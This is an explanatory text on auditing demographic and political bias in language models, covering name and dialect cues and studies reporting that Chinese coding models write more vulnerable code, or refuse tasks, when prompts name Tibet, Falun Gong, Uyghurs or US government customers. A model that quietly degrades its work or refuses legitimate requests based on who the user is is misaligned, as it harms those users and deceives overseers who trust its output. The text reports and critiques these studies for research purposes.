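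The people who rate names for an audit should ideally resemble the people whose decisions it studies. Landgrave and Weller tried to ask legislators about the names, but the legislators would not answer questions about race. They used online workers instead, who were less likely than the legislators to be Republican and more likely to be women. They found few signs that raters' backgrounds affected their perceptions, although Republican raters were more likely to think a name belonged to a migrant.

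A researcher can also state the sender's class or party in the message, but then it matters when the reader sees each fact. An inbox shows the sender's name and subject line, and sometimes a preview, before the reader opens the message. *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry* (Leavitt and Rivera-Burgos, 2024) analyses a study in which legislators must open the e-mail to learn that the sender supports their party. The study aims to test whether legislators still treat Black senders worse when they can't suspect them of supporting the other party. But a legislator who leaves an e-mail unopened because of a Black-sounding name never learns the sender's party. The data therefore can't show whether the legislator didn't reply because of an assumption about party or because of racial discrimination unrelated to party.

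Leavitt and Rivera-Burgos propose two solutions. Researchers can put the party in the subject line, so that legislators see it together with the name, or they can reveal both race and party only in the body, so that race can't affect whether legislators open the e-mail. If some legislators never open the message, the second method understates the discrimination but still gives a lower bound.

This problem mostly disappears when a model receives a single prompt, because the model processes the whole text before it begins to answer. It would return if an AI agent sorted an inbox by sender and then opened only some of the messages.

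### How a model reads a name

Names also differ in how models split them into tokens, the pieces of text that models process. A common name is often one token, while a rarer one may be split into several. In *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, Kong (2026) audited a search model with 60 first names and counted the tokens in each. The model split 16 of the 18 Black-associated names, 12 of the 14 Hispanic ones and 8 of the 10 Asian ones, but only 8 of the 18 White-associated names. Replacing a White-associated name with a Black-associated one therefore often changed the number of tokens too.

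Kong audited a model that scores how well a document matches a query, such as "Who is an experienced doctor?" Swapping names such as Emily and Lakisha in short professional profiles, with nothing else altered, changed the score by 11.4 percent on average. Replacing Emily with invented words such as Zephyrox changed it by 13.7 percent, while changing "ten" to another number changed it by only 1.5 percent. Since a meaningless word had a similar effect to a real name, a large response to a name doesn't show that the model is responding to race. The invented words are an imperfect comparison, though, because they also remove any recognizable name from the profile.

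In Kong's corrected analyses, a difference in the number of tokens had no statistically significant effect on how much the score changed. Matching token counts is still useful when planning an audit, because it is easy and removes one possible explanation in advance. Different models split text differently, so names with the same token count in one model may have different counts in another.

### What models perceive in names

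An auditor can also ask a model directly what it infers from a name. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) had models screen job applicants, assess loans and prioritize patients, using profiles that differed only in the name. The 30 full names comprised five for each combination of two genders and three groups (White, Black and Hispanic). Ten volunteers and four models then rated each name on its own.

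Every volunteer and every model assigned every name to the intended racial group. The names also signalled class. Volunteers read Black names as lower-status in 56 percent of their ratings and never read White names that way. One model rated 93 percent of the Black names as lower-status, while another rated none of them that way. The same set of names could therefore be matched on class for one model and badly mismatched for another.

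The names also differed in familiarity. On a scale from 1 (rare) to 5 (common), the volunteers rated Black names 3.01 on average and names from each of the other two groups 3.95. Two of the models rated Black names least familiar, at 2.37 and 2.87, and the other two rated every group near the middle of the scale.

The Hispanic names had a more serious problem. Volunteers rated the person as born abroad in 95 percent of cases, and two models did so in 70 and 100 percent. Morla and colleagues therefore do not interpret any result for these names as an effect of ethnicity, since a model might be reacting to perceived foreignness. Landgrave and Weller had tried to avoid this problem by pairing Hispanic surnames with English first names, as in Joe Garcia. This helped, since raters were 19 percentage points more likely to think someone was not a citizen if he was called Jose rather than Joe. But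 only 52 to 65 percent of raters thought the study's Hispanic senders were citizens by birth, compared with 78 to 90 percent for the White senders.

Guessing at these associations is risky. In the hiring task, White men's names received the lowest scores in all four results that passed the statistical tests. Morla and colleagues had expected volunteers to find White names the easiest to pronounce, which would have ruled out difficult names as the explanation. The volunteers instead found the Black names easiest and Geoffrey Schroeder hardest. When the researchers removed everyone called Schroeder, the effect shrank in one of the four results and grew in two, so pronunciation probably wasn't the cause. It is also unclear why pronunciation would matter to a model that doesn't pronounce names, unless awkward names are also rarer in its training text.

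The researchers recruited the ten volunteers themselves, so the group doesn't represent the public. A model that rates a name on its own also may not draw the same conclusion when the name appears above a long request.

### Four ways to signal the same race

A name is only one signal of who is asking. Users may also state their race, write in a dialect, or reveal something about themselves in earlier conversations. Many auditors use only one of these signals and treat the result as the effect of race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) uses 14.8 million prompts to test whether the choice of signal changes the result.

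They began with 501 requests for advice and expanded them to 14,440. Users asked whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what salary to request, or whether someone had treated them illegally. The researchers chose questions for which the user's race and gender should not affect the answer, and told the models to reply with only "yes", "no" or a number. They then signalled race in four ways:

- **Name:** a note before the request gave the user's first name, such as Tyrone. The names came from three lists, with 50 names for each combination of race and gender.
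- **Stated identity:** a similar note said, for example, that the user was a Black male.
- **Dialect:** a language model rewrote the request in African American Vernacular English, and a native speaker reviewed the results.
- **Chat history:** a real earlier conversation between a Black or White American and a chatbot came before the request.

Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 answered the requests. For each request, Tonneau and colleagues subtracted the average answer without a cue from the average answer with it, which gave each cue a list of shifts, one per request. They then calculated how closely the lists correlated. A correlation of 1 means that two lists rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

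These invented shifts in recommended salary show what the measure captures:

| Cue | Programmer | Nurse | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black user's name | +$1,000 | $0 | +$3,000 |
| White user's name | +$2,000 | +$1,000 | +$4,000 |
| Black user's dialect | −$2,000 | +$1,000 | −$1,000 |

The effects of the two names on salary have a correlation of exactly 1, because both names raise the lawyer's salary most and the nurse's least. The effects of the Black name and the Black dialect have a correlation of −0.5, although the name and the dialect signal the same race.

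The real results had a milder version of this pattern. The shifts for Black and White users had an average correlation of about 0.98 when the kind of cue was the same, while the shifts for users of the same race had an average correlation of about 0.66 across different kinds of cue. Dialect differed most from the other cues, with an average correlation of about 0.49. Different lists of names correlated at about 0.99 even though they had few names in common, so trying a second list would not have revealed how much the results depended on the kind of cue.

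The correlation of 0.98 shows that the kind of cue changed the pattern of answers more than race did. Much of that change may come simply from putting a note or an old conversation in front of the request. The correlation does not show that the models treated Black and White users equally. In the invented example, it is perfect even though the White user gets $1,000 more every time.

To measure bias, Tonneau and colleagues compared average outcomes for Black and White users, separately for each of the nine combinations of model and topic. In eight of the nine, the results favoured Black users with at least one cue and White users with another, both by more than chance would explain. The same happened for gender in eight of the nine. The direction of bias found with a single cue differed from the direction found with most cues in the same combination in 32.4 percent of cases for race and 22.6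 percent for gender. These figures measure disagreement between cues, not how often an audit is wrong, because the majority could also be wrong.

### Why the cues disagree

The models could rarely identify a user's race from some cues. When Tonneau and colleagues asked them to do so from the same prompts, with "unknown" as an option, GPT-5.2 correctly identified 99.3 percent of the users whose prompts said they were Black. It identified between 8.6 and 35.6 percent from names, depending on the list, and 9.7 percent from dialect. Every model identified fewer than 2 percent from chat history. Morla and colleagues had found perfect recognition from names, but they showed full names on their own, while Tonneau and colleagues' prompts gave only a first name before an unrelated question. An audit that finds no gap with names may therefore have used a cue from which the model usually did not infer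 race.

Yet a model can respond to a cue without identifying the user's race. OLMo 2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, but dialect changed its answers more than those of the other two models. The dialect prompts also had simpler sentences and different vocabulary, and chat histories made the prompts longer and harder to read. In a statistical analysis, the prompt's reading level predicted the answer in all nine combinations of model and topic. The race that the model inferred predicted the answer in seven, and in those it had a larger effect than the race the researchers meant to signal.

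The dialect comparison has another weakness. The researchers had no White counterpart to the requests in African American Vernacular English, so they compared them with the original requests in standard English. A White user who writes informally might get the same treatment as the Black user in this test.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with 10.5 million answers from seven models. Its correlations between cues were higher, between 0.91 and 0.96, because it correlated the answers themselves rather than the shifts in them. Chest pain gets a "yes, see a doctor" and a paper cut gets a "no" whatever the cue, which raises the correlation.

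Weeber and colleagues also found that whether an audit detected a gap depended largely on the cue. They examined 24 combinations of a task with gender, race or age. When the system prompt gave the user's name, only 1 of the 24 showed a statistically significant difference between groups. When users stated their identity in their own message, 20 did. With conversations written by real people, 9 did. The researchers suggest that models may treat a stated identity as a request for a personalized answer. Someone who writes "I am 60" before a question probably thinks their age matters. An audit that uses stated identities may therefore overstate the gaps most users experience, because people seldom state their race or gender before asking for help.

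### Stating an identity and writing in a dialect

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared these two cues directly. They asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to continue 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In one condition, the user claimed to be a Black, Singaporean or White man who worked as a sales executive. In the other, the user made no such claim but wrote the instruction in African American Vernacular English, Singaporean English or standard English. The sentence opening itself stayed the same.

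The two cues for Black users had opposite effects on refusals. The models refused more often when users said they were Black, and almost never when the instruction was in dialect. Answers to the dialect prompts were also slightly closer to the original Wikipedia text, but more negative about the groups they described. Auditors who tested only stated identity would have concluded that the models gave Black users less help, while testing only dialect would have led them to the opposite conclusion.

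It is less certain that dialect caused the second result. The researchers wrote the dialect prompts with a language model's help and checked them against linguistic guidelines, but did not have native speakers write them. The version for Black users began with "Yo" and asked for a "quick lil'" answer, which is very informal as well as Black-sounding. A casual prompt not associated with any ethnic group would have shown how much of the effect came from informality.

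### A worked example: advice for renters

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot gives Black renters in the United States worse advice than White renters about recovering a deposit. Each request gives the same city, lease terms and landlord's reason for keeping the money, so the renter's race should not change which rules apply or what steps the renter should take.

The chatbot's users have accounts, so it often knows their names, and a name is a natural first cue. The ratings that Landgrave and Weller collected show how much the choice matters. All figures are percentages of raters:

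| Name | Perceived as intended race | Working class | Working or lower middle class | Citizen by birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamal Gaines | 85 | 45 | 58 | 80 |
| DeMar Washington | 93 | 29 | 50 | 91 |
| Tyreke Brown | 85 | 20 | 48 | 82 |
| Kobe Jefferson | 82 | 22 | 40 | 91 |
| Ethan Miller | 91 | 12 | 17 | 84 |
| Nicholas Smith | 86 | 17 | 22 | 78 |
| John Ryan | 93 | 16 | 27 | 79 |
| Daniel Schmitz | 90 | 16 | 26 | 90 |

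Jamal Gaines and Ethan Miller would be a poor pair to compare, because 58 percent of raters placed Gaines in the two lowest classes and only 17 percent placed Miller there. Tyreke Brown and Nicholas Smith look well matched if the researcher counts only "working class" ratings, but they differ by 26 points when "lower middle class" is included. Kobe Jefferson and Daniel Schmitz are closer, at 40 and 26 percent, and raters were about equally likely to consider them citizens by birth. Even this pair differs in perceived class, and with fewer than 70 ratings per name, each figure could easily be off by 10 points. The researcher should therefore search a larger database for several names per group, match them on perceived class and age, and then check how many tokens the chatbot's model uses for each name.

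Because matching will not be perfect, the researcher can also state the renter's occupation. Half of the requests under each name could come from a warehouse worker and half from an accountant. If the Black renters get worse advice in both jobs, the model's guesses about their present job can't be the reason, though guesses about their upbringing still could be. Comparing the advice given to warehouse workers and accountants also shows whether the model responds to class at all.

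Dialect is the second cue, since many people write to a chatbot the way they speak. Native speakers of the dialect should rewrite the request, keeping every fact about the lease. The researcher also needs an informal version in standard English to separate the effect of the dialect from that of a casual tone.

A stated identity is more awkward to use because it can give the model a good reason to answer differently. A renter who writes "I'm a Black man, and my landlord kept my deposit" may suspect discrimination, so a good answer might mention fair-housing law. The researcher can instead put the renter's race in the account notes, where it is less likely to seem like part of the complaint, and test how the model responds when the user's race is explicit. Chat history is worth adding only if the chatbot refers to earlier conversations. Those conversations should cover the same subjects for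 both groups, because different subjects could themselves change the answers.

Before comparing advice, the researcher should show the model each version in a separate session and ask for the renter's likely race, class, age and country of birth. Asking in the same session could affect the advice. If the model rarely identifies race from the names, equal advice under those names is weak evidence of how it treats people whose race it can identify.

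The researcher should report the gap for each cue separately, because an average could hide opposite effects. If the advice is worse with Black names, and worse with dialect than with the informal version, the two results together make race a more likely explanation than either would alone. If names make no difference and the advice is equally bad with dialect and with the informal version, the model is probably responding to informal writing. That would still be a fault, since the renter supplied the same facts, but it would affect informal writers of every race.

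## Topics and affiliations as signals

A request may state what the work is for without revealing anything about the user. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike tested whether such details affect the code written by DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January. CrowdStrike reported that the model wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

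### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The researchers compiled 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. Their system prompt began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". They added a kind of organization, a place or group, or both to this prompt, as in "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", and kept the task the same.

The system prompt had 121 versions. The published list fits a grid of 12 contexts and 9 places or groups (with "none" as one option in each), plus 13 named organizations, including CrowdStrike. Pairing each version with 50 tasks gave 6,050 prompts, and the researchers sent each one five times, for 30,250 outputs per model. A judge model rated the security of every program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

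CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when nothing was added to the prompt. The rate rose to 27.2 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system (which runs machinery in a factory or power station) based in Tibet. That is a relative increase of 43 percent, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50 percent. The company also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, but did not give those rates.

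In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) suspected CrowdStrike of picking an especially bad result, because it gave a figure for control systems in Tibet but none for Tibet in general, Taiwan or Hong Kong. Among 120 altered prompts, a few will be well above the baseline by chance. CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest, since it sells security software and ends its article by offering a free trial. Its figures may be accurate, but readers would need the results for all 121 versions to know how typical the Tibet figure is.

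Two more figures had already appeared in the Washington Post in September 2025. The extract in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* gives a rate of 22.8 percent for industrial control systems and 42.1 percent when the Islamic State would be running them. Together with the November figures, they fill part of CrowdStrike's grid:

| Context in the prompt | No place or group | "based in Tibet" | "run by the Islamic State" |
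|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | not published | not published |
| Industrial control system | 22.8% | 27.2% | 42.1% |

If all four figures come from the same experiment, the control system alone accounts for 3.8 of the 8.2 points, nearly half of the gap. Each version of the prompt produced 250 programs, so adding Tibet raised the number of vulnerable programs from 57 to 68, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

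### How a topic can change the job

A name mainly changes what a reader believes about a person. A topic can also change the work, in at least four ways.

A topic or affiliation mentioned in a prompt can change what a good answer is. Software for a US government agency may have to meet federal security standards, and a business in Tibet may need a different payment service or a program that handles Tibetan script. CrowdStrike calls all its added phrases irrelevant to the tasks. That is reasonable for basic security, because a password written into the program is a flaw in any country. A researcher could therefore compare how well code for Tibet, the United States and the Islamic State resists attack, but not whether it complies with American rules.

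A topic can also affect whether the model ought to help. A model has good reason not to help the Islamic State, but no such reason with a company in Tibet or the United States. One reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* asked whether DeepSeek should be providing perfect code for the Islamic State at all. Western models refuse requests for the group but answer those for Falun Gong, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*. The 42.1 percent figure for the Islamic State is therefore more useful as a comparison, showing how the model's code changes when almost any developer would want it to hold back. It is not evidence of unfair treatment in the way that a higher rate for Tibet would be.

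The stakes may also seem different. A fault in an industrial control system can injure people, and a leak from a Uyghur group's website could expose its members to the police. A model might respond by writing more careful code, or by attempting a longer, more elaborate program with more places for mistakes. Higher stakes could then explain a rise in flaws but not justify it, since they call for safer code. A reader can infer little about the stakes from "based in the USA", and somewhat more from "based in Tibet" if they associate the region with political conflict.

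Finally, the phrases differ in length and in how often they appear in training data. "Based in Tibet" adds three words to the prompt, "based in the USA" four and "run by the Islamic State" five. Training data probably contains much more about software in the United States than in Tibet, and much about the Islamic State but little about its software. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how accurately models classified texts about different countries and companies. Accuracy was lower for the countries with the lowest GDP, and the companies with poor results were mostly non-Western or state-owned. Worse code for Tibet could similarly reflect unfamiliarity rather than politics.

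### Adding a phrase or swapping it

In the résumé experiments, researchers gave every applicant a name and compared one name with another. CrowdStrike's headline result comes from comparing a prompt that mentions a customer with one that doesn't. The prompt with the customer gives the program an owner, a purpose and a location, any of which could affect the code.

Adding text that is irrelevant to the task can still change a model's output. In the coding study by Gupta and colleagues, describing the developer changed how many programs were correct. Up to 70 percent of the models' reasoning referred to the developer's background, although the problems were purely technical. The same study found no systematic pattern in security flaws. *The Language of Security* (2026) tested security more directly by removing one grammatical part at a time from prompts for code. Both the part removed and its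 position in the prompt significantly affected how likely the code was to be insecure.

Swapping "based in the USA" for "based in Tibet" avoids most of this problem, because both prompts then have a customer, a purpose and a place, and are nearly the same length. But if code for Tibet is five points more vulnerable than code for the United States, the swap can't show whether the model is doing worse than usual for Tibet or better than usual for the United States. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek's most secure code in the CrowdStrike test was for American projects. A swap might therefore have produced a larger gap than the addition did, though CrowdStrike has not published the American rate.

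The two comparisons also have different practical uses. A company deciding whether to mention its business in a system prompt needs to know what adding the phrase does, while testing whether a model treats customers unequally requires swapping the phrase for another.

### Separating the topic from the extra words

One remedy is a placebo cue, a change of wording unrelated to the topic or affiliation being tested. If "for a local football fan club" raises the rate of vulnerable code as much as a politically sensitive phrase does, the sensitive phrase has no special effect. Several placebos are better than one, because any single phrase may have an odd effect. CrowdStrike's grid already includes some candidates, such as "for a healthcare provider", and their results would show how much the rate changes when the customer is politically unremarkable.

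In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for a complete web application called "Uyghurs Unchained", in a prompt with several sensitive terms. The application had a sign-up form and an administrator's page but never checked whether a visitor had logged in, so anyone could open that page and see users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. Websites for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones. The comparison supports the original finding, but CrowdStrike gave no counts for the football sites, and because the prompt contained several sensitive terms, the test can't show which of them mattered.

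A placebo controls for the effect of extra words but not for the other effects of a political topic. Controlling for those requires a same-type control, which is a phrase of the same kind without the suspected feature. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) applied this method to written answers. On 100 questions about topics sensitive in China, DeepSeek-R1's answers differed from those of other models significantly more than those models' answers differed from each other. On 100 questions about sensitive topics in American politics, DeepSeek-R1 no longer stood out, so political controversy in general was not the cause.

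For Tibet, Bhutan might serve as a same-type control. It is also a Himalayan region that seldom comes up in writing about software, but a Bhutanese factory is not a sensitive subject in Beijing. Each step down this table removes another explanation:

| First prompt | Second prompt | What could explain a gap besides politics |
|---|---|---|
| No added phrase | Control system based in Tibet | Extra length, having a customer, the control system, naming any place, unfamiliarity |
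| Control system | Control system based in Tibet | Extra length, naming any place, unfamiliarity |
| Control system based in the USA | Control system based in Tibet | Unfamiliarity, assumptions about wealth |
| Control system based in Bhutan | Control system based in Tibet | Little, if the model knows about as much of both |

A crossed design varies two things and tests every combination. Crossing the place with the context would show whether Tibet has the same effect on code for a bank as on code for a control system. Crossing the place with the model would show whether the effect is specific to Chinese models. Suppose a Chinese model writes vulnerable code 22 percent of the time for Bhutan and 27 percent for Tibet, while an American model does so 18 percent of the time for Bhutan and 21 percent for Tibet. The rate is higher for Tibet by 5 points in the Chinese model and 3 points in the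 American one, so only 2 of the 5 points are specific to the Chinese model.

*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) applied this idea to the companies that make AI models. It tested models on controversies involving their own developers and other companies, and estimated how much more each model downplayed its own developer's. Treating a controversy as minor does not count as loyalty if every model does so. Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's xAI, had the largest estimate, about six times that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Llama 4 Maverick showed no clear tendency to favor or disfavor its developer, Meta.

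### An attempt to repeat the DeepSeek result

Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh tried several approaches to reproduce CrowdStrike's finding and failed, as Kroiz reported on the forum LessWrong in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. They first ran each of 20 tasks five times with each of two of CrowdStrike's sensitive phrases and five times with a control. This gave 100 programs per version, compared with CrowdStrike's 250. A judge model scored the programs from 1 to 5, and the scores did not differ noticeably between the three versions.

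Next they replaced the general score with a yes-or-no question for each task, such as whether an attacker could slip commands into the program's database through a form. Again they saw no noticeable difference. They also saw none on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a set of security tests by Meta and CrowdStrike that checks code with an automatic scanner instead of a judge model.

They also tested whether the phrases made DeepSeek a worse programmer in general. It solved contest problems and repaired existing software normally even when the prompt described an employer that promoted Falun Gong. It began refusing the repair tasks only when they added that the company was affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

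The attempt's four negative results are weaker evidence against CrowdStrike than they may seem. In the first experiment, the judge rated 85 percent of the programs vulnerable when the prompt had no sensitive phrase, compared with 19 percent in CrowdStrike's test. A reader who looked through the programs agreed that they were very insecure, so an overly strict judge probably doesn't fully explain the difference. The tasks must have been harder to do safely, or the two teams defined "vulnerable" differently. The 85 percent rate also left little room for a sensitive phrase to make the results worse. Kroiz adds that he and Singh had no security background and that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design.

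Still, if mentioning Falun Gong or Tibet reliably made DeepSeek's code much worse, at least one of these experiments should have shown some sign of it. The effect may exist only for certain tasks or phrases. CrowdStrike could help settle the question by publishing its tasks, its instructions to the judge and its results for every version of the prompt.

### Booz Allen's tests with US government users

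In May 2026 the American government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton tested a different cue, the US government as the customer. *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compared four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its technical appendix lists 3,389 test runs with eight coding tasks and 27 versions of the system prompt. Because models often refused, the researchers could score only 1,016 runs for vulnerabilities, which is a small number to divide among five models and 27 prompt versions.

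The design borrows a good deal from CrowdStrike. It uses the same opening sentence in the system prompt, and one version names a financial institution based in Tibet. It also includes the Islamic State and four placebo customers: a football fan club, a personal blog, a hobby photographer and a restaurant. The published results for code compare a US federal agency with no customer at all, while the refusal rates are for US government tasks that touch on subjects sensitive in China:

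| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US federal agency | Refusals of China-related tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% | 2% |

The middle column measures the effect of adding a phrase. Results for the placebo customers could have shown how much of each change came from having any customer, but Booz Allen's charts don't report them separately. The charts also omit the Chinese government agency, the natural swap for the American one. Reporting the changes as percentages makes them hard to judge, because a score that rises from 0.2 to 0.46 and one that rises from 1 to 2.3 both increase by 130 percent.

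The four Chinese models also differ from one another. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that Kimi had a lower overall vulnerability score than the other three and the American model. DeepSeek's small increase contrasts with CrowdStrike's earlier finding that DeepSeek-R1 wrote its safest code for American projects. The two companies tested different versions of DeepSeek on different tasks, so both results may be right.

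Some of Booz Allen's tests replaced the short phrase with a paragraph about the developer, which changed even more variables at once. The neutral paragraph only tells the model that it is a senior engineer and should build the project. The American one mentions a defence contractor, classified systems, strict security reviews and two US security standards. If the code differed, the cause could be the nationality, the secrecy or the explicit demand for security. A better pair in the same set describes engineers at two named companies in much the same words, one working to Chinese standards and the other to American ones.

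Booz Allen asked the models to build or check software for US agencies working against China, then repeated the requests with Russia as the adversary. One request was for a tool to detect Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, and its counterpart named Cozy Bear, a group run by Russian intelligence. If a model refuses only the version about China, a general reluctance to do military work or help the US government can't fully explain the refusal. These Russia controls are the strongest part of the design, but they cover only refusals.

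According to Booz Allen's appendix, every Chinese model refused the China version and complied with the Russia version "in all cases". This contradicts the company's chart, where refusals of China-related tasks range from 8 to 80 percent. The list of 20 prompts contains only nine pairs. The other two prompts, which request a messaging application for Uyghurs abroad and a platform for Chinese whistleblowers, have no Russian counterpart, and the whistleblower prompt is the example printed with the refusal chart. The comparison may well reflect a real difference in refusals, but Booz Allen does not publish the Russian rates that would show its size.

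The code-quality tests have no such control. To find out whether Qwen3-Coder writes worse code for the United States in particular, the researchers would have to compare a US federal agency with, say, a German or Brazilian one. The main report mentions a Russian defence contractor among the simulated users, but the appendix neither lists this user nor gives results for it.

Outside experts interviewed by Fox News disagreed about the findings. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London objected that real government employees are unlikely to name their employer in a prompt, and that such keywords may change the output by themselves. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, found the study credible but thought the difference in security was probably not large in practice. He added that the cue could reach a model without anyone typing it, because an AI agent working on existing software reads the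 files, which often begin with a licence notice naming the company or agency that owns them.

Booz Allen has a stake in the conclusion, since it sells AI evaluation and does technology work for the US government. In its report, the company recommends banning Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure, and says the country needs better ways to evaluate foreign models, an area in which it has invested. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November, in a joint report with the House select committee on China, that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

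### A later test that swaps the customer

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes a test from October 2026 that fixes some of these problems. The company Hirundo had a compact version of Qwen3-Coder repeatedly build the same web service, which let users sign up, log in and store a private secret. Hirundo requested 190 copies for "a US defense contractor" and 190 for "a Chinese defense contractor", so the two prompts differed by a single word. It also requested 380 neutral copies, half for the football fan club from Booz Allen's list and half for no named customer.

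Hirundo ran each program and attacked it with ready-made exploits instead of asking a judge model. In *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*, 三村 (2026) reports that at least one attack succeeded against 70 percent of the American contractor's programs and 59 percent of the Chinese contractor's. The prompts were so alike that extra words can't explain the 11-point gap. The gap is much smaller than Booz Allen's 130 percent might suggest, though the two studies measured different things.

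Hirundo's evidence is also limited to one task, and a different service might produce a different gap. Its three headline results differ in the outcomes and groups they compare. The first compares successful attacks on programs written for the American contractor and the Chinese one. The second concerns a Hong Kong democracy group, whose programs more often let any user read everyone else's secrets. The third compares successful attacks for the American contractor and the neutral customers after an instruction to write secure code, and is based on 70 programs for each prompt. A company that can choose the outcome and the comparison for each claim has more chances to find a gap.

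Hirundo also sells a remedy. It altered Qwen3-Coder to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and reports that all three gaps then disappeared. Luria describes no test of an American model with the same prompts, so it is unclear whether Qwen3-Coder's gap is unusual. An American model might write safer code for the American contractor than for the Chinese one, or treat the two alike.

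## Why pass rates can differ when average quality does not

CrowdStrike, Hirundo and the résumé studies all reported their main results as rates, such as the share of programs that were vulnerable or of applicants who got a callback. These rates depend on how much quality varies as well as on its average, so two sets of programs can be equally good on average and still pass a test at different rates.

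Economists first met this problem in studies of hiring. In 1993 James Heckman and Peter Siegelman criticised a group of audits in which pairs of live testers had applied for the same jobs. Heckman's *Detecting Discrimination* (1998) repeated the criticism with results from three cities. In Washington, only the White tester got the job in 19.1 percent of 241 audits, and only the Black tester in 5.8 percent. The figures were 9.6 and 4.5 percent of 197 audits in Chicago, and 4.8 and 8.3 percent of 145 audits in Denver, where the gap favoured the Black testers. Heckman thought these results showed at most a slight preference for White applicants. He also argued that, because employers consider qualities the researcher doesn't control, audits can find a gap when employers don't discriminate and can fail to find one when they do.

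### How a threshold creates a gap

An employer can read about a candidate's schooling and experience but has to guess at qualities like reliability. Suppose the employer believes that two groups are equally reliable on average, but that one has more people who are very reliable and more who are very unreliable. A candidate with a weak résumé is worth interviewing only if they are very reliable, which is more likely in the more varied group. A candidate with a strong résumé is worth interviewing unless they are very unreliable, which is also more likely in that group. An employer with no preference for either group will therefore call more people from the varied group when the résumés are weak, and fewer when they are strong.

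In *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012), Neumark writes the chance of a callback as:

Φ[(βX + γ − c)/σ]

- **X** is the level of qualifications on the résumé, which the researcher makes the same for both groups.
- **β** is how much each unit of qualifications adds to the employer's estimate of the applicant's productivity.
- **γ** is what the employer adds or subtracts because of the applicant's group. It is zero if there is no discrimination and negative if the employer marks the group down.
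- **c** is the threshold that an applicant must exceed to get a callback.
- **σ** is the standard deviation, or spread, of the qualities the résumé doesn't show. These average zero in both groups, but their spread may differ.
- **Φ** turns the result into a probability. It gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value, so Φ(0) is 50 percent and Φ(1) is 84.1 percent.

Suppose an employer doesn't discriminate (γ = 0) and two groups have spreads of 1 and 1.5, the values Heckman used to illustrate the problem. If the researcher sends résumés that fall one unit below the threshold, the callback rate is Φ(−1), or 15.9 percent, for the first group and Φ(−1/1.5), or 25.2 percent, for the second. The employer appears to discriminate against the first group. If the researcher changes only the quality of the résumés, to one unit above the threshold, the rates are 84.1 and 74.8 percent,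 and the employer appears to discriminate against the second group.

The same arithmetic can hide real discrimination. Suppose the employer marks everyone in the second group down by half a unit (γ = −0.5). With résumés one unit below the threshold, that group's rate becomes Φ(−1.5/1.5), or 15.9 percent, the same as the first group's. If the employer marks them down by a quarter of a unit instead, their rate is 20.2 percent and they look like the favoured group.

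With spreads of 1 and 1.5, a difference in spread alone can produce a gap of at most about 10 percentage points at any level of qualifications. But many gaps in audit studies are smaller than that. In the 2004 résumé experiment, employers would have produced the whole gap of 3.2 points without marking anyone down if they believed that Black applicants' hidden qualities varied about 14 percent less than white applicants'.

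### Neumark's correction

Neumark's solution uses the fact that qualifications have less effect on the callback rate when the hidden qualities vary more. A researcher who sends both weaker and stronger résumés can therefore estimate the ratio of the two spreads. Suppose that in the example of hidden discrimination, the researcher also sends résumés that are half a unit better. The first group's rate rises from 15.9 to 30.9 percent, and the second group's from 15.9 to 25.2 percent. The calculation then has three steps:

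1. Convert each rate to its position on the bell curve. The first group moves from −1 to −0.5, and the second from −1 to −0.67.
2. Compare the movements. The same improvement moved the first group by 0.5 and the second by 0.33. If the improvement is worth equally much in both groups, the second group's spread must be 1.5 times as large.
3. Multiply the second group's positions by 1.5, which gives −1.5 and −1. Both are half a unit below the first group's, so γ is −0.5 and the discrimination is no longer hidden.

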